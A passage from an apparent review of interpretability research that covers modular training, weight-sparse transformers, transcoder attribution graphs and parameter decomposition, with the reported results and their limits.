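In GPT-2 XL, linear maps scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning, while permutations scored 0 for both. Most of the other vision models resembled Swin-Base. The main exception was the ResNet family, in which even linear maps barely separated content from style.

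These retrieval results show that content and style occupy separable directions, but nobody removed the style block and checked that the model could still recognise objects. Such an ablation matters because information can be easy to read from a direction that hardly affects the network's accuracy. In the motion and colour networks, a standard regression method found single directions that predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well, yet removing those directions changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

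The language results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues, who separated broad domains such as grammar and arithmetic in much larger models. Syntax and meaning are more closely related than those domains, and a model may well use different neurons for arithmetic while using the same ones for syntax and meaning.

### Could the search create the separation?

A linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable entries, so a search might find a separation that has little to do with how the network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this objection for methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm and test the match by swapping states between inputs. If the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be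 matched to any algorithm for it. In experiments, flexible nonlinear maps achieved perfect matches even on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

Linear maps avoid this result, and in the same language task they came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained. This supports Saha and colleagues' decision to use only linear maps but doesn't prove that their maps are restrictive enough, so they ran several controls.

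In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels also left almost no separation in Swin-Base. These controls show that the separation depends on real information about the tasks. They are less informative about whether a search with the correct labels could exaggerate a weak separation.

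The overlapping tasks test that better. Saha and colleagues paired DM1 with a version that adds a delay, and with another that adds a signal about which stimuli to attend to. Both variants share DM1's main computation. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052. The method also correctly did not separate the content of digit images from the digit's category, since the content determines the category.

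Fitting the same maps to untrained networks would be a useful further control for the vision and language models. In the recurrent-network experiments, the program saved whichever map scored best during training on an approximate measure of dissociation. This favours high scores, although the final test used new trials. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the search is sensitive to settings such as block size. Some of their vision maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, meaning that they stretched some directions thousands of times more than others.

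The method also requires researchers to name two functions in advance, and it leaves the rest of the network in the residual block. In the motion and colour networks, ablating that block reduced accuracy on both tasks from 0.87 to about 0.72. Both tasks therefore depend partly on the residual block, which the method doesn't explain.

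## Neural networks constrained to be modular during training

Researchers can also train networks to favor separate parts. Some add a penalty for unwanted connections, but a connection can remain if it improves predictions enough. Others impose hard constraints, which the network must always satisfy. Hard constraints are closer to decomposability, but those tried so far limit how many neurons are active or connected, not which input variables each neuron depends on.

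### Penalties on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training. Long connections in a brain cost energy and space, so the method gives each artificial neuron a position on a plane and makes long connections expensive. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ is the strength of the penalty. From time to time, the program also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this lowers the cost. A swap leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can fix poor layouts that gradual changes to the weights can't.

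In one test, a network received four numbers and had to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. It split into two parallel modules, one using x₂ and x₄ and the other x₁ and x₃. These groups resemble the disjoint scopes of a product node, but the penalty doesn't guarantee an exact split. Liu and colleagues' diagrams include every weight and look sparse only because the thinnest lines are invisible. The prediction loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074. In another formula test, it rose about elevenfold but remained small. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

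Visibly separate modules may still depend on each other. A network that learned addition modulo 59 formed three modules, and removing one reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Someone who understood one module would still have to work out how the three combine. The wiring also depended on chance, since random changes of about one millionth to the starting weights noticeably altered the later layers.

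In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their networks controlled an agent that moved through small grids, either to a goal past moving obstacles or to one of two keys. They trained the networks with a logarithmic penalty, which is larger for two weights of size x than for one of size 2x and so favours fewer connections. They then deleted the weakest weights and trained the networks further without the penalty.

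The networks formed a module for each axis of movement. With a strong penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks became fully independent. Because deleted connections are removed entirely, a program can confirm such a split by tracing the remaining ones, much as it would check a circuit's scopes. But the method doesn't guarantee a split. In the key task, both modules used the identity of the target key at every penalty strength, because the agent needs it to choose a direction on either axis.

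To test what the modules did, Soligo and colleagues disabled them one at a time by setting all their parameters to −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional obstacle task, and up and down moves by 95% in a strongly penalised network for the key task. The separation was less clean in a weakly penalised network, where disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, success rates had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

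### Penalties on connections between clusters

Another approach is to choose the groups first and penalise connections between them. Filan and colleagues had already trained small networks with a penalty for low clusterability in 2021 and found little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, applied the idea to a wider range of models and examined whether the resulting clusters were easier to interpret. They arbitrarily divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal blocks and rewarded a high value of

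C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

With four clusters, random weights give a C of about 0.25, and C = 1 means no weight connects different clusters. Because C squares the weights, weak connections contribute little to it. For example, a matrix with two weights of 3 within clusters and two weights of 1 between them has a C of 18/20 = 0.9, even though a quarter of the total connection strength is between clusters.

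A one-layer transformer with all its components completely clustered solved modular addition perfectly. Golechha and colleagues applied the penalty only to the MLP matrices in the larger language models GPT-2 and Pythia, so attention could still mix information from different clusters. Even complete separation would divide only the neurons, so two clusters with no connection between them can still depend on the same pixels.

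The clusters were no more specialised than parts of ordinary networks. In an image classifier, one cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the classifier failed on trucks without it. But blocks of neurons in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes. The language model Gemma, trained further on chemistry problems, showed hardly any specialisation with or without the penalty. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that separate wiring often doesn't produce separate functions. The penalty did make circuits in the image classifier smaller, so there is less to search when tracing a behaviour.

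### Competition between groups of neurons

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) leave the weights unconstrained and restrict which neurons each input can use. They divide a layer into modules and measure each module's energy, the overall size of its activations. The layer passes on only the output of the module with the highest energy and sets the others to zero. This rule applies during both training and use, so it guarantees that each input uses one module in the layer.

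The rule would still allow every input to use the same module. To discourage this, Rossigneux and Haroun convert the energies into proportions, qₖ = exp(Eₖ) / Σ exp(Eⱼ), and compute their entropy, H(q) = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. Entropy is zero when one module has the entire share and highest when all shares are equal. Training minimises

task loss + 0.1 × [average of H(q) over inputs − H(average q)].

The first term in the brackets rewards a clear choice of module for each input, and the second rewards even use of the modules. With four modules, clear and evenly spread choices give 0 − ln 4 ≈ −1.39. The bracket is 0 − 0 = 0 if every input is clearly assigned to the same module, and ln 4 − ln 4 = 0 if every input is split equally among all four. Neither term uses the correct answers, so any link between modules and classes of object arises indirectly.

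The table shows results for photographs from 100 classes, with four modules in one layer. The last column gives the mutual information between a photograph's class and its most active module, in natural-logarithm units. The highest possible value is about 1.39.

| Training method | Accuracy | Information about class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.67% | 0.049 |
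| Competition between modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |

Related classes, such as different dogs or vehicles, often used the same module. Classes from the same broad group shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

The evidence from ablation is weaker. Rossigneux and Haroun removed each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that mainly used it with the loss on other classes. In the layer from the table, the average losses were 22.4 and 11.4 percentage points, a gap of 11.0. The gap in an ordinary network was almost as large, at 10.6. Competition made a clearer difference in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network. A module's activity can therefore be a good predictor of an input's class even when the module is not especially important for that class.

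Most of the reported results also use soft modules, in which a neuron can belong partly to more than one module. In a comparison with four modules, replacing the soft modules with fixed, separate blocks reduced the information about class from 0.64 to 0.41.

Choosing one module per input is more like selecting a branch at a deterministic sum node than like splitting the variables at a product node. The chosen module can use information from the whole image, and all the modules share the layers before and after them.

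In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) apply a similar rule to individual neurons. Each MLP layer in their small language model has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight can be active at any position in the text. To measure how interpretable the neurons are, they had another language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then predict from the description whether it would be active in new texts. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

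They also looked for small circuits behind the model's predictions on 15 prompts. In 14 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it, and the median was 12. But this rule restricts only activity, so a neuron can still connect to every number in the residual stream.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restrict the connections themselves. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls during training, until about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. They also keep only about one in four activations.

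This guarantees that each matrix has few connections, but not that the connections are meaningful. Gao and colleagues expect the constraint to encourage simpler representations. A neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream), so it is harder for the model to spread a concept across many channels.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" should come next.

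For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where components read from or write to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The program learns which nodes to keep by minimising both the task loss and the size of the circuit, usually with a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. It mean-ablates the other nodes, fixing each at its average activation over the training data.

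The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes. This severely damaged performance, even though nearly all of the network remained.

### How a circuit closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose a program contains `print("hello` and the model has to add the closing quotation mark. The opening bracket and quotation mark form a single token. At this token, the first MLP layer computes two signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

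An attention head in a later layer carries this information to the end of the text. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies values from the positions that match best. Here the first signal is the key and the second is the value. The query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value makes a double quotation mark more likely, and a negative value a single one.

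The circuit's four main components are two neurons, one channel for queries and keys, and one for values. They have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. A person could realistically inspect the other 32 as well. The circuit for tracking a variable's type is less isolated, with 100 connections on its main components.

The strongest evidence of understanding comes from a third circuit, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists properly. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make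 it add an extra bracket to a flat list.

Both predictions were correct, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. This partly meets the standard set by Sharkey and colleagues, who ask whether knowing a mechanism lets people predict behaviour on new inputs. However, the bracket circuit's main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, and still spent about a day on each.

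### Few connections but many possible inputs

Weight sparsity limits how many connections a neuron has, but not which inputs can affect it through several layers. If every neuron receives input from five neurons in the layer below, a neuron in the fifth layer can depend on up to 5⁵ = 3,125 inputs. Attention can add more, since a single channel can gather information from every earlier token, as in the bracket circuit. Two neurons with only a few connections each may therefore both depend on the entire text.

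Decomposability requires the children of a product node to depend on separate sets of variables, but it doesn't limit the number of connections below them. Counting a transformer's nonzero weights can confirm that it is sparse, but can't show that two of its parts depend on separate inputs.

### The cost of sparse weights

Among models of the same total size, sparser ones have smaller circuits but predict code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. Larger sparse models can thus be more capable and easier to interpret than smaller ones. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run.

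They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, a problem that Barez and colleagues still considered unsolved in November 2026. Even in the existing models, circuits for harder tasks often spread a concept over several nodes that also do other things. Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of training to produce interpretable models at the frontier of capability.

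A sparse model could be trained alongside a dense one to help explain it, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a similar test, changing a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect.

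### Small circuits that can mislead

A small circuit is useful as an explanation only if the full model works in the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on short stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the model didn't have. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of the normal "he" and "she". A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The normal task needed only about 10 nodes, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough to look like a plausible explanation.

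Another task used prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. But many pruned circuits were almost always wrong on such prompts.

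Drori attributes these failures to the pruning method, not to sparse training. The experiments set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but it required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than the bracket circuit, whose predicted failure on long lists also occurred in the unpruned model.

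### Interpreting single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether a short description can predict where a single weight matters across ordinary text, without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. They take a sample of nonzero MLP weights, set them to zero one at a time, and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes up to 100 descriptions, each a short Python function that picks out positions in a text.

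To test a description, they first restore the weight only where the description applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the described positions reduces the increase to 0.0001, those positions account for 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at the other positions reduces the increase to 0.0008, those account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

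A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The second condition rules out descriptions that score well by applying to nearly every position. In the strictest version of the test, the average score must also reliably reach 0.75 on ten new samples of text. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
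| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The most direct comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the strictest pass rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. About a quarter of the sparse models' more influential weights passed. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted some rates by as much as 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

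Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but they include the weights that are zero, which are easy to explain because they do nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a role that the descriptions couldn't express, since most of the functions checked only one token or its immediate neighbours.

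The test also shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", but that description doesn't explain how the weight changes the prediction. Descriptions of individual weights can still give more detail than a label for a whole neuron. In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and their separate descriptions distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

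## Circuits and parameter components found after training

Developers train most large networks without any of these constraints. One way to find parts in such a network is to rewrite its activations as combinations of learned features and trace how the features affect one another. Another is to split the weights into components. With either method, researchers must show that the network uses the parts they found to compute its outputs, and that a different set of parts wouldn't pass the same tests.

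### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's activation vectors as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. The dictionary can contain many more directions than the layer has neurons, so it can separate features that the layer stores in superposition. Researchers first used these features as the nodes of circuits, which they called sparse feature circuits.

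Connecting the nodes proved difficult. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that such a feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer can therefore involve much of the layer, and the circuits become too large to study. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has many more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. If the transcoder replaces the MLP, each unit can serve as a feature with direct connections to other features.

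Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i, the features aᵢ and the predicted MLP output ŷⱼ at layer j are

aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢ xᵢ) and ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼ a₁ + D₂ⱼ a₂ + … + Dⱼⱼ aⱼ.

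JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer language model and on Anthropic's more capable Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

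Small errors at each layer can add up. Replacing every MLP in the 18-layer model with transcoder features left the most likely next token unchanged on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to the model's output on one prompt. Before drawing it, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors by adding the difference between the actual and predicted MLP outputs at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

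With these quantities fixed, features affect each other linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the total weight of all direct paths between the two. Suppose one source has activation 2 and weight 0.6, a second has activation 1 and weight 0.5, and the correction for transcoder errors contributes −0.3. The target's input is then 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.4, and the target is active if this exceeds its threshold.

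The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the errors. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing a path backward has to stop there.

In one example, the model correctly completes the fictional acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, a path runs from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to a feature that promotes "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

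Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Pruning makes the graph less accurate. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to its important nodes, one with 55 nodes for 70%, and one with 27 nodes for 58%.

Researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

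### What attribution graphs leave out

Error nodes sometimes hide the most interesting part of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling to disguise the request, the model refused. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. When Haiku is asked to choose the year World War II ended from three options, it answers "B", which is 1945. The graph attributes the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945, because that step depends on which tokens the heads attend to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations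 of attention patterns to the graphs. The research group OpenMOSS has also added interpretable attention nodes, and Neuronpedia can now draw such graphs for a small Qwen model.

Features can be narrower than the concepts a person would use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specific features. Because of this problem, called feature splitting, researchers have to group related features by hand.

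A graph can also be easier to read because it leaves out steps. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these repeated steps, making the graph shorter and clearer. But if the original model uses that chain of reinforcement, the clearer graph describes its mechanism incorrectly.

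The corrections guarantee that the corrected model's output exactly matches the original's, so the match can't reveal such differences. To test faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the effects with those predicted from the graphs. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the corrected model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about individual steps than about long chains of steps. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also links a feature's downstream connections to whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

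### Splitting the weights

A transcoder is a different function from the MLP it replaces, so it can produce the right output in a different way. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting the network's own weights into components. Any combination of these components is a possible set of weights for the original architecture.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It writes the weights as a sum of components and uses gradients to estimate which ones matter most for each input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report that each component takes as much memory as the entire network, that the gradient estimates are often inaccurate, and that researchers must choose in advance how many components each input may use. Their stochastic version uses much smaller pieces, and random ablations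 instead of gradient estimates. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including two that the earlier method struggled with.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ + Δ,

where every U and V is a vector. Each product UVᵀ is a matrix of rank one, which the researchers call a subcomponent. Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce, and training keeps it small.

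A subcomponent reads from one direction, V, and writes to another, U. For an activation vector x, its output is U multiplied by the number V · x. If V = (1, −1) and U = (2, 0, 1), the input (3, 1) gives V · x = 2 and an output of (4, 0, 2). The input (2, 2) gives V · x = 0, so the output is zero. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents that tend to be needed together can then form larger parameter components that span several matrices.

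The method has four requirements for these parts:

- Together, they add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Any subset that contains the needed ones is enough to reproduce the network's output on that input.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

A second network estimates how much each subcomponent is needed at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the program multiplies each subcomponent by

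m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A fully needed subcomponent has g = 1, so m is always 1. A completely unneeded one has g = 0, so m can take any value and the subcomponent may be fully active, partly active or switched off. Training adjusts the subcomponents so that the output stays close to the original for different choices of r, and pushes the values of g towards zero.

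The rank-one form limits how complicated a subcomponent can be, but a single subcomponent may still combine two unrelated mechanisms. A further penalty discourages this because it is larger for one subcomponent that is necessary half the time than for two that are each necessary a quarter of the time.

### Why an adversary chooses the ablations

The third requirement is much stricter than requiring that the network still work when all the unneeded parts are removed at once. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the score for some word. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both could count as unneeded under the weaker test. But removing only one changes the score by 5, so an explanation that omits them would be incomplete.

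Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate component for every training text, each built to reproduce the network's output on that text alone. Activating only the matching component would give perfect results, but the components would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. The third requirement rules this out because the components for other texts would interfere if they stayed active.

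The requirement also allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should give the right output on both. Without this property, correct explanations for individual texts might not combine into a correct explanation of the network.

No program can test every combination of ablations, and random ablations can miss the worst cases. Suppose 50 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each add 1 to a score and another 50 each subtract 1. If every r is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 3. An adversary that keeps all the positive contributions and removes all the negative ones changes the score by 50. The new method therefore also trains against an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts each r to make the output as wrong as possible. Bushnaq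 and colleagues found that without this training, an adversary could make the output worse than random guessing.

The same example shows why requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network with many mechanisms in superposition, each inactive mechanism may add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary could keep only the noise of one sign and make harmless mechanisms look important. Bushnaq and colleagues make this harder when they evaluate a decomposition by having the adversary choose one set of r values for a whole batch of texts. They don't firmly say how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations researchers would realistically want to perform.

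### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

The table shows how well different selections of subcomponents predict text. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

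| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 11.8% |

About 2% of the subcomponents in use are enough for a loss of 2.94. The original model reached that loss after only 12% of its training, so that subset leaves out much of what the model learned later.

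The decomposition was only moderately robust to the adversary. The researchers measured the difference from the original predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 rounds of adversarial adjustment, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore destroy the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust.

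The decomposition increased the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. However, transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output, while the decomposition learns to reproduce the final output. The decomposition's advantage disappeared when the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition.

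However, these transcoders worked poorly on activations unlike those they were trained on. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The first group raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on activations with errors. The second group also did badly when tested on the original activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for each other's errors. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all conditions. This supports the view that the decomposition represents the model's own computation more closely than the transcoders do, even though some transcoders reproduced the output better.

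Subcomponents weren't clearly easier to interpret than ordinary transcoder features. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts in which a subcomponent or feature was active and one in which it wasn't, then asked the model to find the odd one out. The two kinds of parts scored about the same once the researchers ignored cases where a subcomponent was only slightly needed.

The decomposition avoided feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available varied by a factor of eight, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. The method could also analyse attention across heads. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each spread over several heads, together directed attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention.

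### How the model chooses "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To explain this, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents needed for that prediction, using both random and adversarial ablations. They kept 150 subcomponents and drew an attribution graph between them.

One of the two strongest pathways begins at "princess", where subcomponents of the first MLP layer respond to female names and other words connected with women. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", and ablating the subcomponent that writes it there changes the top prediction to "his". One of this pathway's subcomponents is also active in other contexts, including scientific texts. The other pathway detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

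A search without random or adversarial ablations kept only six subcomponents, almost all from these two pathways. The table shows the probability of "her" when the subcomponents outside each graph are removed, randomly weakened or controlled by an adversary.

| Graph | Others removed | Others random | Adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |

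The small graph leaves out the subcomponents that suppress other answers, and its prediction fails if an adversary controls the rest of the model. It still looks like a convincing explanation, and it even predicts "her" if "lady" replaces "princess". Bushnaq and colleagues add that small graphs often perform a task better than the full model does, so a high score can be a warning sign. In Drori's experiments with weight-sparse transformers, pruning produced circuits for behaviour the model didn't have.

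The larger graph is more faithful but still incomplete, and the researchers didn't try to understand all of it. It gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when the rest of the model is removed, so it must also lack whatever makes the original model less certain.

A second prompt gives some evidence that the subcomponents have general roles. After "The prince lost", the model predicts "his", and its graph shares 95 subcomponents with the one for "princess". When the model runs on the "princess" prompt with only the six subcomponents from the small "prince" graph, it predicts "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns unless something indicates a woman.

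### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If the description of a subcomponent is right, editing that subcomponent should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They kept the read direction of one of these subcomponents and replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

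The edit worked, but it also affected other text. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small, low-rank change to the weights. With ten examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but unrelated text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Manual edits may be most useful when examples are scarce, or when people need to know exactly what has changed. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be much harder.

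### What the decomposition doesn't explain

An attribution graph between subcomponents shows how strongly they influence each other on one prompt, but not how they combine to produce the output, so nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the graph alone. The graph reduces each nonlinear interaction to one number, which may be quite different on another prompt. Gradients can also badly underestimate some effects. For example, if an attention head already focuses almost entirely on one token, small changes hardly affect it, but removing an earlier part of the model could redirect it completely.

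The method also depends on different inputs requiring different parts of the model. In a discussion of the LessWrong post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers conceded that the method would have trouble separating many mechanisms in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token. Bushnaq and colleagues lack a general measure of how simple a component is, so they instead use its rank and how often the model needs it.

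### Several circuits for the same behaviour

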